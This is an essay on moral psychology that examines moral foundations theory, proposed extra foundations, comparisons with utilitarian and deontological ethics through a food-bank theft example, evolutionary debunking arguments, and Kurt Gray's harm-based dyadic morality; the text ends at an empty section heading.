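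Researchers have to add their own measures of liberty. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* describes a study that asked participants questions about liberty alongside the MFQ. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, participants rated how well arguments about liberty, harm and fairness applied to various opinions. These ratings measure whether people think liberty is relevant to an issue, not how much they value it.

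Others look for liberty in what people write. *LibertyMFD* (2022) and *LML* (2024) are lexicons, lists of words that help a computer recognize when a text is about liberty. For *LML*, researchers had people label posts on several subjects, including vaccination, and found that writers express liberty differently from one subject to another. Such lexicons can detect talk of freedom, but a writer may talk about freedom to persuade readers rather than out of anger at domination.

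### Ownership, honour, waste and honesty

Ownership perhaps has the best case among the other candidates. Wiessner noted that disputes over property arise everywhere, even among the !Kung hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, and that animals recognize and guard their own territories. In *Ownership is (likely to be) a moral foundation*, Atari and Haidt (2023) use a model by the anthropologist Pascal Boyer to argue that ownership meets the theory's five criteria.

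In *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (2023), Boyer explains feelings such as "this is hers" as the product of two mental systems, one for competing over resources and one for cooperating. His model covers squatters and places in a queue as well as ordinary property. If he is right, ownership may not be a basic element of morality, because those systems also serve other purposes. Ownership also overlaps with economic liberty, since the question about successful business people is partly about property.

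The case for honour as a foundation comes from research in Iran. In *Foundations of morality in Iran*, Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) report six studies with 1,945 participants. They tested a Persian version of the MFQ and interviewed people about their values without assuming the theory's list of foundations. Through the interviews they noticed *qeirat*, which involves guarding and protecting female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country. They concluded that it was an additional foundation in Iran.

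The interviews are a strength, because researchers could not have discovered qeirat with a questionnaire written in America. But Atari and colleagues describe it as specific to a culture, whereas a foundation is supposed to be an innate readiness that people share. Qeirat could instead be a virtue that Iranians have built from loyalty, authority and sanctity, with which it correlates strongly. To show that it is a foundation, researchers would need evidence from other societies of a more general readiness behind it, perhaps one for guarding partners and kin. Calling qeirat a moral value doesn't justify it, and a daughter whose father decides whom she may meet could well see his protection as domination.

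There is less evidence for waste as a foundation. Shulman and Mastronarde proposed that inefficiency provokes an emotional reaction unrelated to the other foundations, especially when a group is working towards a common goal. For example, volunteers building a flood wall may well be angry if their leader makes them carry every sandbag twice, even though nobody is cheating. But they might be angry because the delay puts their homes at risk, so a good test would need waste that endangers nobody and takes nothing from other people.

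Honesty has more data behind it as a proposed foundation. When researchers asked people what they felt guilty about, dishonesty came up more often than anything else. Graham and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study by Parkinson and others, in which stories about dishonesty, physical harm and sexual deviance activated different regions. But dishonesty may have come up most often because people have so many chances to lie. The regions active during the dishonesty stories help people reason about what others think, which readers must do to understand a lie even if they don't condemn it.

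### Counting planets

Critics can reasonably ask where the list will end. Suhler and Churchland have suggested adding industry and modesty. Another researcher has proposed splitting sanctity into sexual purity and food purity. Ravi Iyer, one of the theorists, has questioned whether loyalty and authority need to be separate.

Graham and colleagues compare moral foundations to planets. Millions of objects orbit the sun, but astronomers call only a few of them planets. Six, including the Earth, were obvious to ancient peoples. Astronomers found others with telescopes, and for a time disagreed about Pluto. Many parts of human nature likewise affect moral judgment, and the theorists want to identify the most important ones.

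The comparison is fair up to a point. Scientists often begin with incomplete lists, and nobody would reject chemistry because early chemists didn't know how many elements there were. But in 2006 astronomers adopted a definition that excluded Pluto because it had not cleared other objects from its orbit. The theory's five criteria similarly exclude weak candidates, but they don't specify how different two concerns must be to count as two foundations. Graham and colleagues instead look for the foundations "most helpful" for understanding moral thought and disagreement, which depend on the question being studied. For example, liberty helps to explain American libertarians, while qeirat may be more useful in Iran.

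The treatment of equality shows how easily the list of foundations can change. In 2013, Graham and colleagues said equality needed no foundation of its own, because fairness covered equal rewards and liberty might cover political equality. In 2023, Atari and colleagues made it a separate foundation, citing questionnaire data from 25 populations. This may well be an improvement, but it weakens the case for a liberty foundation, which Haidt had introduced partly to explain the desire for equality.

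Experiments like those that separate care from fairness could provide a stricter rule. To separate liberty from ownership, for example, researchers could look for something that changes how people react to a stranger who gives orders but takes nothing, without changing how they react to one who takes a coat but gives no orders.

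## How the theory differs from utilitarianism and deontology

Moral foundations theory is descriptive, whereas utilitarianism and deontology are normative, so adding or removing a foundation would not bring it closer to either. Haidt told Edmonds and Warburton that philosophers can help with what people ought to do, but that what people actually do "is the domain of psychologists".

Either kind of theory can be monist or pluralist. Immanuel Kant, the most influential deontologist, was a monist like the utilitarians, since he thought all duties derive from a single principle.

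| | One basic element | Several basic elements |
|---|---|---|
| What makes acts right | Utilitarianism, Kant | W. D. Ross, Isaiah Berlin |
| What people respond to | Kohlberg (justice), Gray (harm) | Moral foundations theory |

Evidence about how people make moral judgments can decide between the theories in the bottom row. It can't refute a theory in the top row just by showing that most people don't think that way. Haidt acknowledged this about utilitarianism in the same interview.

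### Ross's duties and Berlin's values

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British deontologist W. D. Ross described seven kinds of prima facie duty. A prima facie duty is a consideration that would settle what to do if nothing else were at stake. The seven are fidelity (keeping promises and not lying), reparation for wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. If someone comes across a car crash on her way to meet a friend as promised, she ought to stop and help. Her promise still counts for something, so she owes her friend an explanation. Ross thought that not harming people was usually a stricter duty than helping them, but he offered no formula for weighing one duty against another.

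Ross's list of duties looks a little like the list of foundations. Beneficence and not harming others resemble care, while gratitude, reparation and justice resemble fairness. But Ross includes nothing like sanctity, and he doesn't treat obeying authority as a separate duty. He thought people should obey the law partly out of gratitude to their country, partly because they have implicitly promised to, and partly because good laws benefit everyone.

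The two lists also have different criteria. Haidt and his colleagues want evidence from gossip, infants, other cultures and evolution before they accept a foundation. Ross included a duty if he thought that mature people would find it self-evident on reflection. He wouldn't have added deference just because it was proven to be innate, and he could have included a duty that most societies ignored.

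Isaiah Berlin was a pluralist about values. Graham and colleagues borrowed from him when they remarked that there may be 74 foundations, or 122. Berlin was counting the values that a person could pursue and still be recognizably human. He thought that their number was finite, and that people can understand why others pursue values that they don't pursue themselves. He also thought that real values conflict. For example, a society can't have both complete liberty and complete equality, and it loses something worth having whichever it gives up.

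Graham and colleagues borrow Berlin's idea that people can understand values they don't share, which suits their project well. A liberal who learns how much loyalty matters to her neighbour may understand him better without agreeing with him. Berlin's idea that choosing between values involves real loss is harder to apply, because a survey can show that people feel torn between liberty and equality, but not that both are worth having. Berlin also insisted that he was no relativist, and that choosing between kindness and concentration camps is nothing like choosing whether to take milk in coffee. His work can therefore support the theory's comparison of morality to taste only if that comparison is limited to psychology.

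### A theft from a food bank

Suppose Leo, the treasurer of a food bank, has taken $4,000 from it to pay gambling debts. He makes his friend Nora promise to keep a secret, then tells her what he did. Nora volunteers at the food bank, and Leo once lent her a month's rent when nobody else would. Should she tell the trustees?

A utilitarian would compare how reporting Leo and staying silent would affect everyone's welfare. This example uses invented numbers, including a 60 percent chance that Leo will steal again if nobody stops him.

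| Effect of reporting | Units of welfare |
|---|---|
| The food bank recovers the money and feeds more people | +30 |
| Leo can't steal again (60% × 100) | +60 |
| Leo loses his job and faces prosecution | −50 |
| Leo and Nora lose their friendship | −15 |
| Total | +25 |

So Nora should report him. If *p* is the chance of another theft, the total is 100*p* − 35, so reporting does more good than staying silent only when *p* is above 35 percent. If Leo has stopped gambling and *p* is 20 percent, the total is −15 and she should stay silent.

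A utilitarian would also look for better options. Nora could give Leo a week to repay the money and resign. Suppose there is an even chance that he would agree, and that this outcome would be worth 65 units because he would avoid prosecution. If he refuses, she reports him, and the outcome is worth the original 25. The expected value is 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 25 = 45, which is better than reporting him at once. Her promise and his loan count in these sums only through their effects on how people feel and behave.

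Under Kant's test, Nora may act on a principle only if she could still act on it in a world where everyone did. Suppose the trustees question her and she considers lying to protect Leo. If everyone lied to protect their friends, no trustee would believe a friend's denial, and the lie would not work. So she must not lie, whatever the chance of another theft.

Kant's test is harder to apply to silence than to lying, because keeping quiet about friends' thefts would still work if everyone did it. Kant would then ask whether Nora could want to live in such a world, and she probably couldn't, since she might need a food bank herself one day. But reporting Leo means breaking a promise, and breaking promises whenever they become awkward fails the test as badly as lying does. Kant held that real duties never conflict, so a Kantian has to say that one of these duties is only apparent. It is most plausibly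 the duty to keep the promise, because nobody can bind herself in advance to conceal a theft.

Ross can accept both duties. Nora's promise, her gratitude for the loan and the harm to Leo all count against reporting him, while justice and the needs of hungry families count in favour. She might reasonably judge that the families matter more than a promise she made before she knew what it covered. She would still owe Leo something, perhaps a warning before she goes to the trustees and help finding a lawyer. Another follower of Ross could weigh the duties differently, and Ross has no calculation that would prove either of them wrong.

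A moral foundations theorist can predict how different people will judge Nora. People who score high on fairness should be more likely to want her to report a cheat, and those who score high on loyalty should be more likely to want her to protect a friend. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* quotes one of the MFQ's loyalty statements, which is that people should be loyal to relatives who have done something wrong. People who score high on authority may feel that the trustees have a right to know. Care gives no clear prediction, because someone can feel compassion for hungry families or for Leo. Sanctity probably matters little, unless the money came from a church collection.

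In 2013 Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young found evidence for the part about fairness and loyalty. People who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing, and so were people who had just written an essay praising fairness, compared with those who had written one praising loyalty. *Morality for Us versus Them* (2018) proposes that people apply the foundations differently to those close to them and to distant others, so the same person might report a stranger but protect Leo.

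Nora can't work out what she should do from any of this. If she learned that 70 percent of her town would keep quiet, she would know what her neighbours were likely to think of her, but she would still have to decide whether they were right.

### Foundation scores and sacrificial dilemmas

To compare people's judgments with philosophical theories, psychologists mostly use sacrificial dilemmas, in which the only way to save several people is to kill one. The best known is about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Utilitarianism seems to recommend the push, so psychologists call approving of it "utilitarian" and refusing it "deontological".

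In 2015 Damien Crone and Simon Laham asked 307 people to judge dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, and compared their answers with their foundation scores. People with higher care scores were less willing to sacrifice the one person, and so were people with higher sanctity scores. The two scores explained similar amounts of the variation, even though the dilemmas seem to be entirely about harm. People with higher loyalty scores were more willing to make the sacrifice.

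The result suggests that even a simple choice between deaths involves more than concern about harm. It doesn't show what sanctity contributes. Religious people may score high on sanctity and also believe that only God may take a life, so their religion could explain both answers. Loyal people also aren't necessarily utilitarians. Someone who would sacrifice one person for the group might refuse to sacrifice one member of the group for five outsiders, whereas a utilitarian would treat the two cases alike.

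Most people would not push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, but most would flip a switch that diverted it onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In 2001 the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered dilemmas of both types. Dilemmas that involved harming someone up close, like the push, produced more activity in regions associated with emotion. Greene thinks quick emotional reactions drive deontological judgments, and slower deliberation supports utilitarian ones. Haidt (2007), in *Moral Psychology and the Misunderstanding of Religion*, describes Greene as treating Kant's philosophy, which was meant to base morality on reason alone, as a sophisticated justification, made up afterwards, of gut feelings about rights.

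Later research supports part of this account. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2021) reports eight studies in which people who reasoned better or more carefully leaned towards saving the greater number, but were no less concerned about doing harm. *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson, 2024) extends the finding to dilemmas in which the person answering would be the one to die.

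But people can approve of the push for reasons that have little to do with utilitarianism. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found in 2011 that people with more psychopathic traits were more likely to approve of it, presumably not out of concern for the five people it would save. Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and others therefore separate two parts of utilitarian thinking: willingness to harm one person for the greater good, and equal concern for everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers. Trolley dilemmas measure only the first. Bostyn and colleagues (2021) note that people who endorse utilitarian principles tend to accept such sacrifices and people who endorse deontological ones tend to refuse them, but the effects are small. They conclude that answers to dilemmas reflect many processes rather than commitment to a philosophy.

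Greene's claim is therefore a reasonable account of why many people refuse to push, but a weaker account of deontology. A Kantian asked about Leo can give an argument against lying. Whether that argument is good doesn't depend on what happened in her brain beforehand, just as whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on the hunch that led the mathematician to it.

### Can evolution discredit an intuition?

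Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, points out that a standard way to attack a moral theory is to show that it conflicts with common intuitions about some case. He argues that if those intuitions are only a "biological residue of our evolutionary history", it isn't clear why they should count. Singer is a utilitarian, and utilitarianism is the theory philosophers most often attack this way.

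This is called a debunking argument because it uses a belief's origin to undermine the belief. One version is aimed at the binding foundations.

1. The binding foundations give people intuitions that disloyalty, disobedience and desecration are wrong.
2. People have these foundations because they helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
3. They would have helped just as much if there were nothing really wrong with such acts, so evolution was not tracking moral truth.
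4. An intuition deserves weight only if the process behind it tends to track the truth, or if there is independent support for it.
5. There is no independent support for these intuitions, so they deserve no weight.

On this argument, the intuitions may be true, but having them is no reason to think so, just as a clock that stopped at three gives nobody a reason to think that it is three. We have more reason to trust eyesight, because ancestors who were wrong about where the lion was were more likely to be killed. Ancestors who offended their group may also have suffered, but for breaking its code, whether or not the code was correct.

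The claim about survival depends on nativism, and the evidence for nativism is thin for authority and sanctity. In *You Can't Learn About Morality from Brain Scans*, a review of Greene's book *Moral Tribes*, Nagel calls evolutionary theory about human psychology "necessarily speculative". If children learn deference from their culture, the argument has to be about culture instead. A critic could still say that cultures don't track moral truth either, but would have to show it, since people in a culture sometimes change their moral views for good reasons. Defenders of loyalty can also reject the argument's last step and support loyalty independently, for example by arguing that friendship is part of a good life and is impossible without loyalty.

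A bigger difficulty is that the theory gives care and fairness evolutionary origins too, and evolution would have favoured both whether or not suffering is bad and cheating is wrong. If the argument discredits loyalty, it seems to discredit compassion too. The philosopher Sharon Street accepted in 2006 that such arguments apply to all our evaluative attitudes, and used them against the view that moral truths exist independently of what anyone values.

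Singer responds by giving up much of ordinary care as well. Evolution can explain why people feel more for a child in front of them than for a million children abroad, and he thinks this difference should not affect our moral judgments. He keeps the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which he says does not seem to be a product of our evolutionary past. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later argued that evolution would be unlikely to favour equal concern for strangers, because people who had it would lose out to people who looked after their own. They think reason better explains how anyone came to believe in it.

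This reply defends impartiality well. But "five deaths are worse than one" also depends on the belief that death is bad, and evolution explains few beliefs more easily than the beliefs that death and pain are bad. Kahane has made this objection. A utilitarian who rejects every intuition with an evolutionary explanation may be left with the principle that everyone counts equally but no view of what is good or bad for anyone.

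Greene replies differently, by comparing the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Moral feelings are the automatic settings. They work well on the problems that shaped them, such as getting members of one group to cooperate, but badly on unfamiliar problems, including disputes between groups whose feelings differ. For unfamiliar problems, Greene recommends the manual mode, which in his view means looking for whatever makes people happiest overall. Feelings about care and fairness are no exception. He defends happiness as a common currency that people from different groups can all use, so he doesn't need to prove that it is the one true value. Nagel, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *Our Moral Brains* (2013), takes this to mean that moral psychology is more fundamental than moral philosophy.

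Greene also argues that automatic settings respond to things that don't matter morally. In one of his experiments, people were more willing to sacrifice the man on the bridge by using a switch to open a trapdoor than by pushing him with their hands. Hardly anyone thinks, on reflection, that using your hands makes a killing worse. The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that this judgment is itself a moral intuition, reached without empirical evidence, and that the argument depends on it and not at all on the brain scans.

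Berker's point applies to the binding foundations too. We can't tell from facts about evolution whether a person's national origin is a good reason to help her or an irrelevant one. Someone who wants to reject loyalty but keep compassion needs a moral argument for treating them differently, because both have the same sort of evolutionary origin.

### Jost's charge

John Jost, the psychologist who won the first award for suggesting liberty as a foundation, also raised a normative objection to the theory in 2009. According to Graham and colleagues, he argued that calling loyalty, authority and sanctity "moral" could legitimize jingoism, blind obedience, prejudice and racism.

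They mostly accepted Jost's criticism, calling it a "valid critique" of some of their work, including Haidt and Graham's 2007 paper, which had blurred the line between describing moral concerns and endorsing them. But they answered that the theory itself is purely descriptive.

In another essay that year, *Moral Psychology and the Misunderstanding of Religion*, Haidt told readers that they could accept his findings and still reject the binding foundations as "ancient and dangerous psychological systems" that underlie fascism, racism and homophobia. But he comes close to a recommendation when he adds that religious Americans are happier, healthier and more generous than secular ones, and that this should give secular liberals pause.

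Jost returned to the question in his review of *The Righteous Mind*. In extracts reprinted in The Monkey Cage's *Jost Haidt* (2012), he asks why some people think their disgust makes it acceptable to mistreat gay couples or, a generation ago, interracial couples. He regards the impartial concern that many liberals aim for as a "tremendous cultural achievement", and complains that Haidt dismisses this possibility.

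Haidt's theory classifies disgust at an interracial couple as a moral reaction if the person who feels it also thinks the couple are doing wrong. This is the right classification for a psychologist, because many segregationists sincerely believed they were defending morality, and a theory that left them out would describe people as nicer than they are. Calling a reaction moral doesn't imply that it is right, just as calling a belief religious doesn't imply that its god exists. But in ordinary speech "moral" is a word of praise, and readers may well take it as approval. Psychologists could test how often they do.

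Past disgust at interracial couples is a better argument against relying on sanctity than sanctity's evolutionary origin is. Nearly everyone now agrees that this disgust was wrong, which is a reason to distrust similar feelings today. But the argument depends on moral judgments that people have already made, and it applies to care as well, since colonial officials often said, and sometimes believed, that they ruled other peoples for their own good.

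Haidt has made the opposite complaint about psychologists like Jost. He writes that for decades they traced conservatism to strict parents or fear of change, and so "used psychology to explain away conservatism". Jost replies that explaining a belief is different from explaining it away, and that a belief's origin doesn't determine whether it is valid. He is right, since a tradition may be worth keeping even if some people value it because they fear change. Jost accused Haidt of blurring this same distinction.

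### Harris and the science of well-being

The writer Sam Harris thinks science can answer moral questions as well as describe how people answer them. In *The Moral Landscape*, quoted in Scientific American's *Be wary of the righteous rationalist*, he says that moral questions have right and wrong answers, just as questions of physics do. He argues that moral questions are about well-being, which researchers can investigate as they do diet and disease.

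Harris suggests that the foundations may all be forms of concern about harm. In an example that Graham and colleagues quote, he suggests that believers object to someone desecrating a Qur'an because they think harm will come to them or their tribe, if not in this world then in the next. On his view, if there is no god to punish anyone, the act does no harm and isn't wrong. Graham and colleagues answer that even if Harris were right about values, this wouldn't help anyone understand how morality actually works. The reply is fair, but it doesn't address his normative claim. It also omits an objection that Harris's own standard allows, that desecrating the book may cause real distress to people who hold it sacred.

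Haidt answered the normative claim in 2014, when Harris invited criticism of his own book. In *Why I think Sam Harris is wrong about morality*, Haidt asks readers to compare two lives. One person enjoys 60 easy and pleasant years, then spends the last 20 feeling that it was all a waste. Another works hard, fails repeatedly and is seldom happy until 60, then has 20 years of success and a sense of deep meaning. Haidt thinks that most people would choose the second life even if the first contained twice as much happiness, added up moment by moment, and that no measurement could show them to be mistaken.

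This is a strong objection to adding up happiness, but Harris can reply that a sense of meaning is part of well-being. He often compares well-being to health, which doctors study even though it is also hard to define. The comparison works for easy cases, since 80 years of misery would be worse than either of Haidt's lives, but it is less helpful for hard ones. Once well-being has several parts, someone has to decide how much meaning is worth how much pleasure, which is a value judgment rather than a measurement.

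Haidt also argues that moral truths depend on what kind of creatures people are and on their time and culture. He compares them to prices. It is a fact that gold is worth more than silver, but only because people trade. He thinks people can still criticise other societies, and that a culture that oppresses groups of people against their will is worse than one that doesn't. But he doesn't think ancient Rome had a duty to stop human rights abuses in neighbouring kingdoms, because moral standards had not yet developed that far.

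The comparison between moral truths and prices is awkward for a critic of oppression. Nobody in a market can call the going price of gold wrong in the way that abolitionists called their society wrong about slavery. If moral truths emerge from a culture's shared standards, it is hard to see how the abolitionists could have been right before most people agreed with them.

Harris's sharpest reply is to Haidt's remark that every longstanding way of life contains some wisdom about suppressing selfishness and helping people to flourish. The blog post *Harris responds to Haidt* (2014) quotes Harris asking whether anyone feels nostalgic for the "wisdom" of the Aztecs, whose human sacrifices presumably suppressed selfishness and gave people a shared sense of purpose. Haidt could answer that "some wisdom" is a modest claim, and that he has never said that all moralities are equally good. But the example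 shows that a practice isn't justified just because it binds a group together.

### Haidt's qualified utilitarianism

Haidt does have a normative view, which he states in only a few passages, collected by Juzaszek (2022) in *Haidt's Durkheimian Utilitarianism*. He says he doesn't know which moral theory is best for people's private lives. For laws and public policies in Western democracies, whose citizens disagree about morality, he sees "no compelling alternative to utilitarianism". In a note he specifies rule utilitarianism, which recommends the system of rules that would do the most good in the long run. A rule utilitarian might want food banks to require volunteers to report all thefts, even if reporting Leo would do more harm than good.

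Haidt calls his version of utilitarianism Durkheimian after the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that people need to belong to groups that limit what they do. Durkheim called the lack of shared norms anomie and believed that it drove some people to suicide. So Haidt wants lawmakers to treat social order as precious and hard to achieve. He asks them only to be open to the possibility that loyalty, authority and sanctity have "a crucial role to play in a good society". Still, he wrote in 2007 that, as a secular liberal, he thought societies based on contracts and individual rights, like those of Western Europe, offered the best hope of living together peacefully.

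Much of this is utilitarianism with an extra claim about the facts. Suppose a government is considering a year of compulsory national service. Any utilitarian would count the lost wages and the useful work. Haidt would also count any gain in trust between citizens, and no utilitarian could object if the gain is real. Whether it is real is an empirical question, and comparing individuals won't answer it. For example, religious Americans may be happier than secular ones because they belong to close congregations, but Denmark and Finland are among the least religious countries and regularly rank near the top of happiness surveys.

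In *The Taste for Being Moral*, his 2012 review of *The Righteous Mind*, Nagel argues that Haidt makes loyalty, authority and sanctity merely useful. Religion, patriotism and sexual taboos would matter only because they help people achieve the greatest total good. Nagel doubts that they could do so if people saw them that way. For example, a soldier who thinks loyalty is just a means of raising national welfare may not be very loyal.

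A utilitarian can reply that lawmakers and citizens don't have to think alike. Courts have witnesses swear on a Bible or a Qur'an, and a judge who believes in neither can see that the oath makes believers more truthful. It works because the witness doesn't see it as just a means of getting truthful testimony. But this reply is weaker in a democracy, where citizens choose the lawmakers and can read their reasons. Bernard Williams called a similar arrangement "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite that understands the real purpose of the rules and a population that doesn't.

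Nagel also asks what Haidt can mean by believing his own moral views are true, if evolution explains why people have moral views at all. Juzaszek considers a related objection fundamental: even if the foundations describe human morality accurately, why should anyone keep following them?

Juzaszek tries to defend Haidt by treating the foundations as valuable in themselves. Haidt calls himself both a pluralist about values and a utilitarian, and on Juzaszek's interpretation the two positions fit together because welfare has several parts. The values built on the six foundations are part of a good human life because human nature has both an individual and a social side. Different societies can combine these values in different ways, though not every combination lets people flourish. This would answer Nagel's complaint that Haidt treats loyalty as merely useful. Haidt could also answer the debunking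 argument by saying that there are no moral truths outside human nature for evolution to have missed.

Juzaszek presents this as a charitable reconstruction, and it commits Haidt to more than he has said. In the passages Juzaszek quotes, Haidt says that the binding foundations may help to make a good society, which could be true even if they were only useful. The reconstruction also leaves unclear which parts of human nature are valuable. Graham and colleagues think that people are better prepared to learn revenge than forgiveness. If being part of human nature were enough to make something valuable, revenge would be valuable too, and a theory that excluded it would need some other standard.

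## Whether all moral judgment comes down to harm or cooperation

The psychologist Kurt Gray thinks people judge acts immoral because they perceive harm in them. If he is right, loyalty, authority and sanctity are not separate sources of moral judgment. His monism is about psychology, so it doesn't depend on whether utilitarians are right about value. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry also offers a single explanation of morality, but his is cooperation.

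### An agent and a victim

Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, report that people who read "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" automatically think the man did something immoral, although "gish" isn't a word. Since readers don't know what the act was, they must be reacting to the structure of the event, in which someone deliberately does something to a vulnerable person, who suffers.

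In dyadic morality, "harm" means that an agent intentionally causes damage to a vulnerable patient, a being that can suffer. The damage can be physical, mental or spiritual. The person judging only has to perceive these elements, so someone who believes that curses kill will see harm in cursing a neighbour. *No Absolutism Here*, by Gray and Schein, applies this to genetically modified food. Opponents can condemn the food because it seems harmful to them, even if scientists have shown that it is safe. Harm also comes in degrees, and an act should seem more immoral the more it seems to involve someone deliberately hurting someone defenceless.

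"Dyadic" refers to the two minds. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) draws on a survey in which people compared the minds of adults, babies, animals, God and others. People distinguished agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. They held beings with more agency more responsible, and gave more rights to beings with more experience. A puppy can feel a lot but plan very little, so people protect it and don't blame it for chewing a shoe. They see companies as able to plan a lot but feel very little, so they blame companies but are less inclined to protect them.

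Gray calls the dyad a template, not a strict definition. The template for "dog" is an animal with fur, a tail and a bark, although some dogs lack one of these. McHugh's group object in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* that Gray and his colleagues still describe moral situations by a fixed set of conditions, whereas people's use of categories shifts with the context. If the dyad is only a template, some acts might fit it badly or not at all and still count as immoral, just as a hairless dog is still a dog. Gray therefore needs a stricter definition to claim that *all* moral judgment involves perceived harm.

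### Gray's argument

Gray has developed his argument since 2012, and *Outraged* (2025) presents it to general readers. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The acts that people most readily call immoral, such as murder and assault, have a deliberate agent and a suffering victim.
2. People also see victims in acts that researchers call harmless, and they see them too quickly to be making up reasons.
3. The more harm people perceive in an act, the more they condemn it. If an act breaks a norm and disgusts them but seems harmless, they find it odd or rude rather than immoral.
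4. So perceived harm is what turns disapproval into moral judgment, whatever kind of act it is.
5. People who disagree about morality therefore see harm in different places, and psychologists don't need separate foundations to explain why they disagree.

For the third premise, Schein and Gray give the example of a man who spits in his soup at a restaurant before eating it. People find this disgusting, but few would want him punished. However, many of the poorer participants in Haidt's 1993 study wanted to stop a family from eating its dead dog, and the adults seldom named a victim.

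The theory has changed. Schein and Gray admit that its 2012 claims "outpaced the evidence". Their later version has three ingredients: a broken norm, a bad feeling and perceived harm. They compare these to the heat, oxygen and fuel that a fire needs. *Outraged* adds that our ancestors were prey more often than predators and so evolved to be very alert to threats.

Schein and Gray accept that people hold many different values. They think the foundations are labels for kinds of value, as "jazz" and "folk" are labels for kinds of music, rather than separate mental mechanisms. On this view, conservatives moralize chastity because they think unchastity is harmful. One of their examples is Anita Bryant, who campaigned against gay rights in Florida in the 1970s. Bryant believed that gay rights would persuade children to be gay, which would destroy their souls, undermine the family, bankrupt the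 nation and end in anarchy. Schein and Gray think she opposed gay rights because she believed they would do this harm. Because harms such as national bankruptcy are so far-fetched, an intuitionist would suspect that she had already decided homosexuality was wrong before she thought of them.

### Finding victims

Gray and Adrian Ward asked roughly 100 people from several cultures to name an act that is morally wrong. Gray and colleagues report that 51 percent named murder, rape or some other direct harm, 19 percent stealing, 10 percent cheating or lying, and 7 percent adultery. This is good evidence that harm is typical of immorality, but it doesn't show that all immoral acts have harm in common. Similarly, most people asked to name a bird would name one that flies, even though some birds, such as penguins, can't.

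In another study by Gray and Ward, people read about someone burning a flag. They then rated either how painful two injuries would be, such as stubbing a toe, or how disgusting two foods would be, such as a tin of sardines. The more immoral people thought the flag burning was, the more painful they expected the injuries to be. Ratings of the foods showed no such link, so a general bad mood doesn't explain the result.

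Gray, Schein and Ward published five further studies in 2014. People who had to judge "harmless" wrongs quickly still saw victims in them and, if anything, saw more than people who could take their time. If people condemned an act first and invented a victim later to justify themselves, those in a hurry should have reported fewer victims. In the other studies, "harmless" wrongs also brought harm to mind and made people perceive more suffering.

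These results count against slow rationalization, but they don't show that people perceive the harm before they condemn the act, because both could happen within a second. Gray's theory predicts that condemnation can come first. He thinks that people who see a wrongdoer fill in a victim, just as people shown three notched discs in a well-known illusion see a triangle that isn't there. He calls this dyadic completion. But if people fill in victims whenever they think an act is wrong, they would do so even if the sense of wrongness came from loyalty or sanctity.

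An example from *Is Anything Sacred Anymore?* (Ditto, Liu and Wojcik, 2012) shows how hard it is to tell whether perceived harm causes a moral judgment or results from it. In February 2012 John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House, attacked a rule requiring faith-based organizations to include contraception in their employees' health insurance. He said that it violated the First Amendment and that it "harms some of our nation's most vital institutions". His belief that the rule was harmful may have led him to object, or he may have come to believe it because he already objected.

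Perceived harm also doesn't always predict whom people condemn most. Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Uhlmann (2012) doubted that such a simple model could explain everything known about moral judgment. Tannenbaum and Uhlmann had earlier found that people thought a man who beat his girlfriend's cat had a worse character than a man who beat his girlfriend, though they considered beating the girlfriend the worse act. Gray can answer that his theory is mainly about acts, but much everyday moral judgment is about people.

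### Impure or just weird?

In 2015 Gray and Keeney criticized the stories researchers use. Stories about harm tend to involve abuse or murder, while stories about sanctity involve eating dogs or having sex with a chicken. Participants rated the sanctity stories as weirder and less severe. Earlier research had found that people treat impure acts, more than harmful ones, as signs of bad character, but Gray and Keeney found that weirdness and severity explained this difference better than moral content did. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an SPSP blog post, Schein and Gray cite a correlation of 0.87 between ratings of harm and impurity, so the two share about three quarters of their variation.

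Jesse Graham replied that same year, arguing that weirdness is part of impurity. People call some acts impure partly because they seem unnatural, so a researcher who removes the weirdness may remove some of the impurity too. It would be like testing whether height helps basketball players by comparing only players with the same reach. Controlling for severity doesn't raise this problem, because sanctity violations need not be mild.

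Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, matched harmful and impure acts for severity and varied the amount. The harmful acts included killing two deer or 50 while hunting, and throwing a small or a large rock at a farm animal. The impure acts included drawing graffiti on two churches or 50, and eating a small or a large amount of flesh from a corpse. Participants rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 100.

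| | Extra wrongness of the larger harm | Extra wrongness of the larger sanctity violation |
|---|---|---|
| First study (177 people) | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| Second study (81 people) | 12.0 | 2.9 |

If people condemn acts in proportion to perceived harm, 50 defaced churches should seem much worse than two. Rottman and Young think people treat impurity like contamination, where a trace is enough. A defender of dyadic morality could say that the first offence already ruins the soul, so later ones do little further harm, but this describes spiritual harm just as a sanctity theorist describes contamination.

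The amounts may not have been as well matched as the wording suggests. A large rock can kill an animal that a small one would only bruise, while building a huge house on sacred ground (another of the stories) is offensive in much the same way as building a tiny one. Weirdness is a less likely explanation, because people still responded to the amount when researchers later added harms that were also weird.

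The correlation between harmfulness and impurity was only 0.06 across Rottman and Young's 16 acts, far below 0.87. Both figures could be correct. If a list of acts runs from swearing to murder, people will probably rate the worst ones high on everything. Rottman and Young chose acts of similar severity that were meant to be clearly harmful or clearly impure, so an act could be rated high on one measure and low on the other. The 0.87 correlation is therefore weak evidence that harm and impurity are the same thing.

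### When harm covers everything

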